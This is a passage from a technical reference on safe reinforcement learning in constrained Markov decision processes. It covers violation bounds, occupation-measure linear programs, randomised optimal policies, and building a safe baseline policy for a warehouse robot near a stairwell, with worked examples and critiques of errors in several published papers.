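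$$\rho=p-\min_{\pi}S(\pi).$$

The high penalty must be large enough that no policy can gain by breaking the limit. With N = 20 and p = 0.01, it is at least 2,100 moves per fall, far above the 340 at which the robot changes routes. The algorithm takes ρ as an input, so someone must know how safe the safest policy is before the learner has found that policy.

Two papers from 2026 go further. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the limit by an amount that starts large and shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover. For large K, this holds the total excess to Õ(1), a constant apart from logarithmic factors. In exchange, the *regret*, which is the performance lost relative to the best p-safe policy, grows like K^(5/6) instead of √K. Yu and colleagues keep both the total excess and the regret at Õ(√K). They need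 no margin, so their bound holds even if the safest policy only just meets the limit. Their method also works for very large state spaces if the costs and transitions are linear in known features. The learner must be given the full cost functions after each episode, but not the transition probabilities. This is easy to arrange in a reach-avoid task, because the designer defined U and knows which states are unsafe.

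The exponents are easier to compare when converted into how many times more episodes each method needs to halve its bound on the *average* excess per episode.

| Method | Bound on total excess | Factor in episodes to halve the average | Must know the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | 4 | no |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | K^0.93 | about 16,000 | yes, for the settings in its theorem |
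| Stradi and colleagues | √K | 4 | yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | about 2 | yes |
| Yu and colleagues | √K | 4 | no |

A bound on the total excess also caps the number of episodes that exceed the limit by at least ε. Each such episode adds at least ε to the sum, so there can be at most V⁺(K)/ε of them. With a total excess of 20, at most 2,000 episodes can have used a policy more than one percentage point over the limit. To cap the number of episodes that exceed the limit by any amount, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* suggests aiming at p − ε instead of p. For a method with a √K bound, the suitable ε is of order K^(−1/4), and then at most about K^(3/4) episodes exceed the original limit. This suits generous limits better than strict ones. If the omitted constants are 1 and p = 0.05, for example, the new limit p − ε is positive only when K exceeds 160,000.

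### What p-safety in every episode permits

Some algorithms, examined in a later section, keep every policy p-safe with probability 1−δ. Even when this guarantee holds, a learner with p = 0.05 that uses its full allowance in each of 20,000 episodes will have about 1,000 episodes with an unsafe entry, give or take 60. If δ = 0.05 and nothing is known about what happens when the guarantee fails, the bound on the expected number of such episodes rises from 1,000 to 1,950.

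The stronger promises change this number little, as the formula pK + V(K) shows. A learner with a √K bound on its net violation may have some multiple of 141 additional failures in 20,000 episodes, but all the promises except the strongest also allow the 1,000 failures that p permits. Only a smaller p reduces that 1,000. To expect no more than one failing episode in 20,000, the designer has to set p = 0.00005. Being 95 per cent confident that a single policy meets that limit would take about 60,000 crossings without a fall, by the calculation in the first section. The learner will make only a third that many, so the confidence has to come from something other than trial runs.

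### Why the stronger promises need prior knowledge

The robot faces two doors, one leading to the loading dock and the other to the stairwell. The stairwell is behind the right-hand door in building 1 and the left-hand door in building 2. The robot cannot observe any difference between the buildings before its first move.

The robot's first policy takes the left-hand door with some probability α. Its failure probability is 1 − α in building 1 and α in building 2. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. If p is below 1/2, no first policy is p-safe in both buildings.

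Choosing α at random does not help the robot either. To be p-safe, it needs α ≥ 1 − p in building 1 and α ≤ p in building 2. For p < 1/2 these conditions cannot both hold, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and both can be at least 1 − δ only if δ ≥ 1/2. So when p and δ are both below 1/2, no learner can promise p-safety in every episode for both buildings, and the promise already fails in the first episode. The promise of no unsafe entry fails too, because it would need zero risk in both buildings. Each building has a perfectly safe policy, but the robot has no way of telling which building it is in.

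If the wrong door leads to a fall only with probability q, the same argument rules out every p below q/2. A robot can meet any limit above q/2 in both buildings by choosing a door with a fair coin toss. More doors increase the risk. If only one of n doors is safe and the others always lead to a fall, the first policy's risk, averaged over the n possible buildings, is 1 − 1/n whatever the robot does. The argument fails if the robot has prior knowledge that distinguishes the buildings, such as a floor plan or a camera view of the stairs.

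Now suppose the left-hand door is known to be safe but slow, and the right-hand door leads to either a shortcut or the stairwell. The robot can't tell which without trying it. If the robot must never enter U, it can't try the right-hand door even once, because any positive probability of trying it would mean a positive probability of a fall if it leads to the stairwell. The robot will therefore use the slow door in all K episodes, even when the other door is a harmless shortcut. A learner with a safe starting point can guarantee that it never enters U, but only by avoiding everything whose safety it would have to discover by trial.

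A positive p changes that. The robot may take the unknown door with probability p in each episode, because even in the worst case its policy then fails with probability p. At p = 0.05 it will try the door after 20 episodes on average, at p = 0.01 after 100. This only works if the known policy leaves part of the allowance unused. If the slow route has a risk s₀ of its own, the probability θ of trying the unknown door has to satisfy

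$$(1-\theta)s_0+\theta\le p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta\le\frac{p-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

If the known policy's risk s₀ equals the limit p, no risk is left for exploration. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* therefore assumes a known policy with a risk strictly below the limit, and Zuo and Stradi assume the same together with an upper bound on that risk. This assumption explains why these two papers can prove safety in every episode with high probability, while *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, which starts without such a policy, calls it impossible.

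### Learning hazards from failures

A learner that starts without a safe policy will have to fail sometimes, but its failures can be surprisingly infrequent if some policy π avoids hazards altogether, so that S(π) = 0. The requirement that S be zero is called an *almost-sure* constraint.

Suppose a learner never repeats an action in a state where that action has led into U. When it has ruled out every action in a state, it treats that state as unsafe and also rules out any action that leads there. Each failing run rules out at least one new state-action pair, so the number of failing runs cannot exceed the number of ordinary states times the number of actions. On a floor with 400 squares and four commands, that means at most 1,600 falls, however long the robot keeps working. The learner never rules out an action that a zero-risk policy needs, because it rules out only actions after which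 failure has a positive probability whatever the robot does next.

In the five-state example, only two state-action pairs can lead directly into the unsafe state: action 1 in state 2 and action 1 in state 3. Such a learner therefore fails at most twice, whereas one that used the full allowance of p = 0.5 would fail in half of all episodes. However, the best zero-risk policy has a higher expected cost, −0.218 compared with −0.397 for the best policy at p = 0.5.

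The rule limits how many failures occur but not when they occur. An action with a one-step risk of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, so even a long run without failures does not show that no more will occur. If designers know a lower bound μ on every nonzero one-step risk, about 3/μ trials without a failure are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an action has no one-step risk. The rule is also useless on a floor where every route carries some small risk, because each command eventually causes a slide and the learner ends up ruling out its own starting square.

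Such a floor requires a positive p, and the learner then gains much less information from each failure. One fall proves that an action has some risk, but it takes many trials to determine whether the risk of a whole crossing is above or below 5 per cent. The known bounds reflect this. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* covers the case in which the learner knows the risk level of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It proves a bound that does not grow with K, but only on the net violation, so safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones. Zuo and Stradi cite an earlier algorithm that first searches for a safe policy and then relies on it, with a total excess of order 1/ρ⁴, which does not grow with K either. In a reach-avoid task, however, the margin ρ cannot exceed p, since no policy has a risk below zero. The factor 1/ρ⁴ is therefore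 at least 160,000 at p = 0.05 and at least 100 million at p = 0.01, before any factor for the number of states.

### What each promise presupposes

The last column gives the number of failing episodes to expect in 20,000 at p = 0.05, if the learner uses its whole allowance.

| Promise | What has to be true or known beforehand | Failing episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Net violation grows more slowly than K | A p-safe policy exists, for dual and primal-dual methods usually with a margin. The learner need not know the policy. | About 1,000, plus a term of order √K for the better methods |
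| Total excess grows more slowly than K | A p-safe policy exists. Several of the cheaper methods also need the size of the margin. | The same |
| Every policy is p-safe with probability 1−δ | The learner knows a policy with a risk strictly below p and an upper bound on that risk. | About 1,000, possibly more with probability δ |
| No run ever enters U | The learner knows actions that never lead to U and that suffice to reach the target. | None |

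## Finding the best safe policy when the transition probabilities are known

When the transition probabilities are known, finding the best safe policy requires only calculation, not learning. The best safe policy is the one with the lowest expected cost among all policies with S(π) ≤ p. Several learning algorithms repeat a version of this calculation before every episode, using estimated probabilities. Any mistake in the calculation therefore carries over into learning, and more data will not correct it.

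### Why dynamic programming fails

Without a limit on risk, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards. It chooses the best actions for the last states first, then keeps those choices fixed while choosing actions for earlier states. This relies on the *principle of optimality*: from any state a run reaches, the rest of the best policy is also the best policy for a task that starts there. Mazumdar and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the principle does not hold for constrained Markov decision processes.

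The five-state example with p = 0.5 shows how it fails. The dangerous choice is action 1 in state 2 or 3, which has a one-step risk of 0.8 and yields the most reward in state 3.

A backward calculation starts with state 3. For a task that began there, the best p-safe policy would take the dangerous action with probability 0.625, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. With that fixed, the same limit allows the dangerous action in state 2 with probability 0.571. Action 2, which leads mostly to state 3, is then the better choice in state 1. The resulting policy has an expected cost of −0.377. The best p-safe policy for the full task has an expected cost of −0.397 and always takes the dangerous action in state 3. It still meets the safety limit because many of its runs never visit state 3. The acceptable risk in state 3 depends on how often the policy gets there and how much risk it takes in state 2, but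 neither is known when the backward calculation chooses the policy for state 3.

Dynamic programming works again under a stricter constraint. In their 2021 paper, Wisniewski and Bujorianu define *relative safety*, which requires that in every ordinary state, the probability of moving straight into U is at most q times the probability of moving straight into E. This can be checked one state at a time. With q = p/(1−p), it guarantees a failure probability of at most p from every ordinary state. (Their lemma states the implication in the other direction, but the proof establishes this one.) In the five-state example, the rule gives the same policy as the backward calculation above, but it is much more restrictive in the warehouse. Where the dock is more than one move away, the probability of moving straight into E is zero, so the rule allows no risk of moving straight into U. If the three slippery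 squares are not next to the dock, the rule forbids the short route however large q is.

### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

Optimising the probabilities π(a | x) directly is also awkward, because S(π) contains products of them. In the five-state example, a policy that takes actions 2, 1 and 2 in states 1, 2 and 3 fails with probability 0.08, and one that takes actions 1, 2 and 1 fails with probability 0.224. Averaging them state by state gives the coin-tossing policy, which fails with probability 0.42. The average fails more often because each original policy takes the dangerous action only in the state it seldom visits, and averaging removes this coordination between its actions in different states.

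The difficulty disappears if the unknowns are visits instead of action probabilities. For now, let every episode end at τ, the first visit to an unsafe or target state. The *occupation measure* of a policy is the table of numbers

$$\gamma(x,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr_\pi[X_t=x,\ A_t=a,\ t<\tau],$$

the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state x during an episode. These are not probabilities, and they can exceed 1 if runs return to the same state.

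The expected cost is each action's cost times the expected number of times the policy takes it, and the failure probability is the same sum with the one-step risk κ in place of the cost:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\,c(x,a),\qquad S(\pi)=\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a).$$

Both are linear in γ. Averaging the *visits* of the two policies above gives a failure probability of (0.08 + 0.224)/2 = 0.152. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin at the start of the episode and following the chosen policy to the end.

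Not every table of non-negative numbers describes the visits of a real policy. The numbers have to balance: the expected number of visits to a state must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus one if runs start there. For example, if the wheels spin with probability 0.1 and leave the robot on its starting square, the expected number of visits v satisfies v = 1 + 0.1v, so v is about 1.11. With this balance as a constraint for every ordinary state y, the problem becomes

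$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\quad &\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\,c(x,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_a\gamma(y,a)=\mathbf 1[y=x_0]+\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\,P(x,a,y)\quad\text{for every ordinary } y,\\
&\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a)\le p.
\end{aligned}$$

All sums over x run over the ordinary states, and the symbol **1** is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. This is a *linear program*, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and standard software can solve it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method well known and cites Altman's 1999 book.

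The solution is a table of visits, and the policy follows from it by division:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\gamma(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\gamma(x,a')}.$$

The policy can take any action in a state with no visits. Substituting the policy into the balance equations gives one linear equation per ordinary state, with the total visits to each state as the unknowns. If the process is certain to leave the ordinary states under every policy, these equations have only one solution. The table and the policy's true visits both satisfy them, so they must be the same. Conversely, any policy, even one that remembers its whole route, produces visits that satisfy the constraints, so none can do better than the program's solution.

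Without that certainty of leaving, the program may have no minimum. If the robot has a command to stand still, the visits in which it uses that command on a square appear on both sides of the square's balance equation and cancel. Nothing then limits the number of these visits, so if standing still has a negative cost, the total cost can fall without bound.

### The best policy in the five-state example

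Let m be the probability that the first move leads to state 2. From the transition table, m = 0.1 + 0.8γ(1,1). The balance equations eliminate all other unknowns except the visits with a dangerous action, and the expected cost comes down to

$$-0.2-0.02\,m-0.08\,\gamma(2,1)-0.3\,\gamma(3,1).$$

The risk constraint is 0.8γ(2,1) + 0.8γ(3,1) ≤ 0.5, so a policy can take at most 0.625 dangerous actions per episode on average. A dangerous action carries the same risk in either state, but it lowers the cost by 0.3 in state 3 and by only 0.08 in state 2, so the policy should take all 0.625 in state 3.

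That requires 0.625 visits to state 3. Runs get there directly with probability 1 − m and through state 2 with probability 0.2m, which makes 1 − 0.8m together. Since a larger m lowers the cost slightly, m should be as large as this requirement permits:

$$1-0.8m=0.625,\qquad m=0.46875,\qquad \gamma(1,1)=\frac{0.46875-0.1}{0.8}\approx0.461.$$

Increasing m further would shift some of the risk to state 2 and raise the cost. The best p-safe policy therefore takes action 1 with probability 0.461 in state 1, always takes action 2 in state 2, and always takes action 1 in state 3. Its expected cost is −0.2 − 0.009375 − 0.1875 = −0.396875.

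Mazumdar and colleagues report the same cost in their 2026 paper, with the probability rounded to 0.46. At that rounded value, the policy's failure probability is 0.50048, just over the limit. The error is harmless here, but a policy that uses the whole allowance has no room for rounding.

### Why the best policy randomises

The example has eight deterministic policies. The best p-safe one takes actions 1, 2 and 1, with a failure probability of 0.224 and an expected cost of −0.302. Changing its action in state 1 lowers the cost to −0.478 but raises the failure probability to 0.736. The first policy's failure probability is less than half the limit of 0.5 and the second's exceeds it, so the optimal policy mixes the two in the proportion that meets the limit exactly.

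Larger problems also need very little randomising. A linear program with a finite minimum in non-negative unknowns has an optimal solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and at a corner, the number of unknowns above zero is at most the number of constraints. This program has one balance constraint per ordinary state, plus the limit on risk. If every ordinary state receives visits, each needs at least one action with γ above zero. Only one further action can then be above zero, so the policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. On a warehouse floor of 400 squares, some optimal policy gives a fixed command on at least 399.

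Going from the safer policy to the riskier one lowers the expected cost by 0.176 and raises the failure probability by 0.512. In the mixture, the expected cost therefore falls by 0.34375 per unit of added failure probability. If the designer raised p from 0.50 to 0.51, the best expected cost would fall by about 0.0034.

With a penalty of 0.34375 per failure, both policies have the same penalised cost, −0.225. Any lower penalty favours the riskier policy, and any higher one favours the safer policy or one with even less risk. As in the warehouse, no penalty makes a policy that fails with probability 0.5 the unique optimum. But the penalty of 0.34375 does give the right optimal cost. Subtracting the penalty times the permitted failure probability gives −0.225 − 0.34375 × 0.5 = −0.396875, the minimum found above. When these two values agree, the problem has no *duality gap*. The agreement here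 follows from the general theory of linear programs.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu claim the same for their stricter problem, in which the limit applies from every ordinary state and each state has its own penalty. Their 2021 proof is less convincing because it moves the penalties inside the sum over future visits, which in general is valid only if all the penalties are equal.

### When a run continues after an unsafe state

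If a robot can drive out of the oil and carry on to the dock, costs keep accumulating after τ, and the program has to count those visits as well. Mazumdar and colleagues keep them in a second table. The first table, γ, still counts visits before the first unsafe or target state. The second counts visits from the first unsafe state until the target:

$$\beta(x,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr_\pi[X_t=x,\ A_t=a,\ \tau\le t<\tau_E].$$

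The objective becomes the sum of (γ + β)c. The balance constraint for γ stays as it was, and β has two of its own:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{for ordinary } y:\quad &\sum_a\beta(y,a)=\sum_{x\notin E,\,a}\beta(x,a)\,P(x,a,y),\\
\text{for } y\in U:\quad &\sum_a\beta(y,a)=\sum_{x\ \text{ordinary},\,a}\gamma(x,a)\,P(x,a,y)+\sum_{x\notin E,\,a}\beta(x,a)\,P(x,a,y).
\end{aligned}$$

Under the first line, a run that has already failed can enter an ordinary state only from a state it also visited as a failed run. Under the second, visits to an unsafe state come both from runs that fail at that moment and from runs that failed earlier. The risk constraint remains Σγκ ≤ p, without β, because only a run's first unsafe state counts.

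To obtain a policy, Mazumdar and colleagues add the two tables and divide:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\gamma(x,a)+\beta(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\big(\gamma(x,a')+\beta(x,a')\big)}.$$

They state that this policy solves the original problem. They cite a proposition in Wisniewski and Bujorianu's *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) for the program.

The six-state example with memory has already shown that merging can break the limit. A smaller process, constructed for this reference, shows why. Moves have zero cost unless stated otherwise. From s₀, the action "safe" leads to s₁, while "risky" has a cost of −0.1 and leads to s₁ or the unsafe state u, each with probability 0.5. From u, the process continues to s₁. In s₁, action a leads to the target, while action b has a cost of −1 and leads to a second unsafe state u′ and from there to the target. Let p = 0.5. Every run reaches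 the target within four moves, so the example satisfies Mazumdar and colleagues' assumptions about episode length.

A run that has passed through u has already failed, so taking b afterwards adds no risk, and the optimal policy always does so. If the policy chooses "risky" with probability r, half of those runs fail at u and then collect the −1. The policy can use the rest of the allowance by taking b in runs that have not failed, which also collect −1 each. Half of all runs therefore collect the −1 whatever the value of r, and the expected cost is −0.5 − 0.1r. This is lowest at r = 1, so the optimal policy always chooses "risky", then takes a if the run has not failed and b if it has. The program's solution has γ(s₁,a) = 0.5 and β(s₁,b) = 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.5 and an expected cost of −0.6.

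The merged policy takes b half the time, whatever has happened before. Half of its runs fail at u. Of the other half, which arrive in s₁ safely, half now take b and fail there, so the failure probability is

$$0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75.$$

| Policy | Failure probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program's solution, a before a failure and b after it | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| Merged policy | 0.75 | −0.6 |
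| Best p-safe policy without memory ("safe", then b half the time) | 0.50 | −0.5 |

The merged policy has exactly the cost that the program computes, because it reproduces the total visits up to the target. Adding the balance constraints for γ and β gives a correct balance for these totals. The merged policy does not reproduce how the visits divide into those before and after a failure. The risk constraint depends on that division, so checking only the cost would not show whether the policy satisfies the constraint.

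Changing the formula for combining the tables cannot fix this, because the program's minimum is −0.6 and no p-safe policy without memory gets below −0.5. If policies may depend only on the current state, as Mazumdar and colleagues define them, the program and the original problem have different minima, so the program does not solve the problem for which they cite the 2023 proposition. If policies may have memory, the minima agree, but the merged policy does not solve the original problem.

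The excess can be much larger than in this example. In a longer version, there are twenty copies of s₁ in a row, each with the same choice between a and b. The state u′ leads to the next copy, and "risky" leads to u with probability 0.01. With p = 0.01, the program again uses the whole allowance at u, and the 1 per cent of runs that fail there take b at every later opportunity. In all runs, the merged policy takes b with probability 0.01 in each copy. It avoids every unsafe state with probability 0.99²¹, so it fails in 19 per cent of runs, which is nineteen times the limit.

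The repair is to keep the two tables apart and derive two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{before}}(a\mid x)=\frac{\gamma(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\gamma(x,a')},\qquad
\pi_{\text{after}}(a\mid x)=\frac{\beta(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\beta(x,a')}.$$

The robot follows the first policy until it enters an unsafe state and the second from then on, so it needs one bit of memory. This bit serves the same purpose as Ni and Kamgarpour's extra state variable. Before a failure, the process follows γ, so its failure probability is Σγκ, which the program limits to p. In the small example, the failure probability returns to 0.5 and the cost stays at −0.6.

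When an unsafe state ends the episode, β disappears and merging does no harm. The 2026 paper says that its safety proof is similar to the one in the 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues, where unsafe states always end the episode. They also do so in the five-state example, the 2026 paper's only numerical test, so it could not have revealed the error. But the paper's learning algorithms also derive their policies from merged tables, so where unsafe states can be left, their safety guarantee needs the extra bit even after the estimates are exact.

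### Large and continuous state spaces

The program has one unknown for each pair of state and action, or two with β. A floor with 400 squares and four commands therefore gives 1,600 unknowns, or 3,200 with β, and a program of that size is easy to solve. The race car of Vignola and colleagues observes 45 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten parts would give 10⁴⁵ states, which is too many for the program to be solved.

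In 2014, Kariotoglou and colleagues handled continuous states with a linear program whose unknowns are values instead of visits. For each step before the deadline, the program solves for a function that gives the best achievable probability of success from every state. It minimizes the function's average value while keeping the value in each state at least as large as the expected value after any possible action. Because there are infinitely many states and actions, there are also infinitely many constraints. Kariotoglou and colleagues therefore build the function from a finite number of bell-shaped curves and impose the constraints only at randomly sampled pairs of state and action. Without sampling error, the result would be an upper bound on the probability of success, because restricting the function to these curves can only raise the computed value. A safety guarantee requires a lower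 bound.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) extends such programs to the smallest and largest probabilities of reaching a set or staying inside one. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) again uses occupation measures, now defined over time and a continuous state space, to compute an upper bound on the worst-case probability of an unsafe state, so any error in the bound makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

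## The safe starting policy and the knowledge it needs

Before the first episode, the robot has observed no moves, so every set of transition probabilities is compatible with its data. It has no reason to trust the linear program's solution for any one of them. The example with the two doors showed that no first policy is p-safe in both buildings unless the robot already knows something that tells them apart. The designer therefore has to supply a first policy that they know to be p-safe, called the *baseline policy* π_s. The robot uses it until it has enough data to certify a better one.

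### Assuming a baseline

The simplest approach is to assume that the learner starts with a baseline policy π_s. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) both do this, and both assume that the learner also knows the baseline's expected safety cost, which in a reach-avoid task is the failure probability s₀ = S(π_s). The first paper adds that its learner does not need the exact value of s₀. Bura and colleagues call their baseline "inexpert". It respects the limit but tries too few actions in too few states for the learner to get an accurate model just by repeating it.

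Both papers require s₀ to be strictly below p. The gap leaves room for exploration and also makes it possible to certify the baseline from data. A careful learner adds a margin for error to its estimate of the risk, so that the sum is above the true risk with high probability. If the true risk were exactly p, the sum would, with high probability, stay above p however much data the learner collected, and the learner could never certify the baseline.

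In practice, the operator might use operating records to bound s₀. If the warehouse robot has made about 600 crossings by the long route without a fall, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that s₀ is at most 0.005, half the limit of p = 0.01. But if the records are misleading, the robot may exceed the limit from the first episode. Since δ covers only errors that arise during learning, the operator must add the remaining 5 per cent to it, and can claim a confidence of only 1 − δ − 0.05 for the whole run.

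Sometimes a safe baseline can be derived from the structure of the problem. Bura and colleagues mention an earlier method, AlwaysSafe, for factored models, in which the state consists of separate variables. A safe baseline is easy to generate in such a model, but the method can't be used with other kinds of model.

### Building a baseline from safe actions

In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues showed how to construct a safe starting policy instead of assuming that the designer already knows one. The designer needs to know only one safe action for each ordinary state that borders U, meaning an action that never leads straight into U. On a slippery floor, there may be no such action next to the stairwell, so in 2026 Mazumdar and colleagues allowed the safe action a probability of up to h of entering U in one step.

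In each bordering state, the baseline takes the safe action with probability q and splits the remaining probability equally among the other actions. In all other ordinary states it may take any action, and Mazumdar and colleagues have it choose at random.

To bound S(π_s), start with a single step. The designer knows nothing about the other actions and has to assume that each of them leads into U with certainty. The one-step risk in a bordering state is then at most

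$$q\,h+(1-q)\cdot 1 = 1-q(1-h).$$

In the other ordinary states it is zero. The failure probability is the expected sum of the one-step risks, and if no episode lasts longer than T_max steps, that sum has at most T_max terms:

$$S(\pi_s)\le T_{\max}\big(1-q(1-h)\big).$$

The right-hand side is at most p if

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{1-p/T_{\max}}{1-h}.$$

Since q is a probability, this is possible only if h ≤ p/T_max. With h = 0, the condition on q reduces to q ≥ 1 − p/T_max.

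The condition on h is strict because small risks accumulate. A robot that spent 1,000 steps beside the stairwell, with a risk of 0.009 at each step, would almost certainly fall, even though 0.009 is below p = 0.01. The table shows the largest permitted h and roughly how many trials without a fall the designer would need in each bordering state to be 95 per cent confident that h is that small.

| p | T_max | Largest h | Trials per bordering state |
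|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0005 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

In the last row, the 2026 relaxation gains very little over requiring zero risk. Checking the command by trial would mean sending a robot to the edge of a stairwell 300,000 times, which is impractical. The evidence has to come from the system's design instead, such as a brake that holds on any floor. An engineer who can justify a risk of 0.00001 from the design can often justify zero risk too. An operator who tests a baseline as a whole needs only a few hundred crossings, because each crossing tests all of the baseline's steps together.

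### The baseline in the five-state example

In the five-state example, p = 0.5 and T_max = 5. Action 2 never leads into the unsafe state, so h = 0 and the formula gives q ≥ 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. At q = 0.9, the baseline takes action 2 with probability 0.9 in states 2 and 3, and it tosses a fair coin in state 1. Its failure probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}S(3)&=0.1\times0.8=0.08\\ S(2)&=0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2\times0.08=0.0944\\ S(1)&=0.5\times0.0944+0.5\times0.08=0.0872.\end{aligned}$$

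Mazumdar and colleagues report a risk of 0.116 for this policy, about a third higher than the correct 0.0872. Both figures are far below the bound of 0.5. The bound allows for five steps in bordering states, but the baseline spends an average of 1.09 steps there. The bound also assumes that action 1 always fails, although it fails with probability 0.8. Using the true figures for both gives 1.09 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0872 again.

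The exploration bonus in the 2026 algorithm has p − s₀ in its denominator, so the learner needs a value for s₀. Mazumdar and colleagues say they computed theirs, but that requires the transition probabilities, which the learner is supposed not to have. Their list of inputs to the algorithm includes neither s₀ nor T_max, though the bonus contains both. Without the transition probabilities, the learner has only the bound on s₀. At the smallest permitted q, this bound equals p, so the guaranteed margin is zero and the bonus is infinite.

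The designer can avoid this by choosing a larger q. At q = 0.95, the bound falls to 0.25, which guarantees a margin of at least 0.25. The largest margin the construction can guarantee is p − T_max·h, at q = 1, so h must be strictly below p/T_max and preferably well below it. The printed 0.116 is wrong but harmless, because it understates the margin. A smaller margin also weakens the performance guarantee, by an amount that a later section works out.

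### The proxy set

Mazumdar and colleagues call the bordering states the *proxy set*, U′. It contains every ordinary state from which at least one action can lead into U in a single step:

$$U'=\{x\ \text{ordinary}:\ \kappa(x,a)>0\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

If the stairwell occupies one square of a 400-square floor and the robot never slips more than one square north, south, east or west, then U′ has four squares. The designer needs a safe command only for those four, and the robot can explore the rest of the floor.

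In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues explained that only states in U′ can make a transition into U, which is the definition above. Their formula requires every run to hit U′ before U, and this must hold from every ordinary starting state. If it had to hold only from the initial state, that state alone would qualify as a proxy set, because every run starts there.

The 2026 description adds a second condition, that the process moves from any proxy state into U in one step with probability 1. Its own example does not meet this condition, because the proxy set is states 2 and 3, and action 2 never leads from either of them into U. If a state did meet the condition as worded, no action there would be safe and the baseline could not exist. The printed formula for the condition adds up the risks of the different actions, and for states 2 and 3 that sum is 0.8, not 1. The 2024 description is therefore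 the better one to use, since it does not include this condition.

Free exploration outside U′ has no immediate risk, because a run has to enter U′ before it can fail. Once it stands in a proxy state x′, it fails with probability S(x′), whatever it did before. For any policy and any ordinary state x outside U′, therefore,

$$S(x)\le\max_{x'\in U'}S(x').$$

The 2024 paper states this inequality too strongly, for every proxy state instead of for the maximum. In the five-state example, the baseline gives S(1) = 0.0872, which is larger than S(3) = 0.08.

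The robot's actions elsewhere can still raise the risk, because they affect how often it returns to U′. Suppose the safe command beside the stairwell carries a 0.0001 risk of a fall each time it is used, and the exploring policy steers the robot back there 500 times per episode. The robot then falls in about 5 per cent of episodes, even though it takes the safe command on every visit. The construction guards against this through T_max, which limits the number of returns under any policy. Exploration elsewhere is completely harmless only when h = 0 and q = 1.

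Knowing the proxy set helps the learner gather data. In the five-state example, a designer who doesn't know it has to treat state 1 as a proxy state too, and the baseline then takes action 1 there with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner collects a fifth as many observations of that action, and the failure probability barely improves, from 0.0872 to 0.0826. In simulations averaged over five runs, Mazumdar and colleagues found that the learner lost less performance when it knew the proxy set. But the designer's proxy set has to be correct. If a wet floor lets the robot slide two squares, the true proxy set is larger than the designer's, and the baseline may choose dangerous commands at random in the squares the designer left out.

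### The bound on the length of an episode

The construction depends on a maximum episode length, T_max, but an episode can be certain to end without having a maximum length, as in the spinning-wheels example. In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues explicitly assumed that T_max exists and that the designer knows an upper limit for it.

With finitely many states, assuming a bound on episode length that holds for all policies means assuming that no run ever visits the same state twice. If a run could return to a state, a policy that gives every action some probability could repeat that loop any number of times, and its episodes would have no maximum length. The five-state example satisfies the assumption because its runs only move forward, from state 1 to 2 to 3. The assumption fails on a warehouse floor, where the robot can drive east and then west again. Even the baseline has no maximum episode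 length there, because it chooses its commands at random away from the stairwell.

One remedy is to stop every episode after N steps, wherever the robot happens to be. This makes T_max = N true by force, at some cost:

- Somebody has to fetch the robot from the middle of the floor.
- The step number has to become part of the state, since the model must include the moment at which the run ends. With 400 squares and N = 1,000, the learner faces up to 400,000 states instead of 400.
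- The designer must decide whether a run that was cut short counts as a failure, which is the choice between S and F_N described earlier.

If the robot will later run without the cut-off, the limit no longer covers everything that can happen. Its failure probability can then be as high as

$$S(\pi)\le \Pr_\pi[\text{failure within } N \text{ steps}]+\Pr_\pi[\tau>N].$$

The last term is small for a policy that makes steady progress. If the long route takes 20 successful moves and the wheels spin on one command in ten, the robot needs more than 29 steps in about 0.03 per cent of crossings. The term can be close to 1 for a policy that makes slow progress.

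The baseline itself can do without T_max. Its failure probability is the expected sum of one-step risks, so it is enough to bound the *expected* number of steps that the baseline spends in the proxy set. Call this bound M. Then

$$S(\pi_s)\le M\big(1-q(1-h)\big),$$

and M replaces T_max in the formula for q. Suppose the only proxy state leads back to itself with probability 1/2 at every step, and a run that leaves it never returns. Then M = 2, and at p = 0.01 the safe action may have a risk of up to 0.005, although no T_max exists. A baseline that keeps well away from the stairwell can have an M far below 1. The designer still needs prior knowledge to bound M, and the exploration bonus in the 2026 algorithm would continue to use T_max.

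### Estimating the failure probability of a given policy

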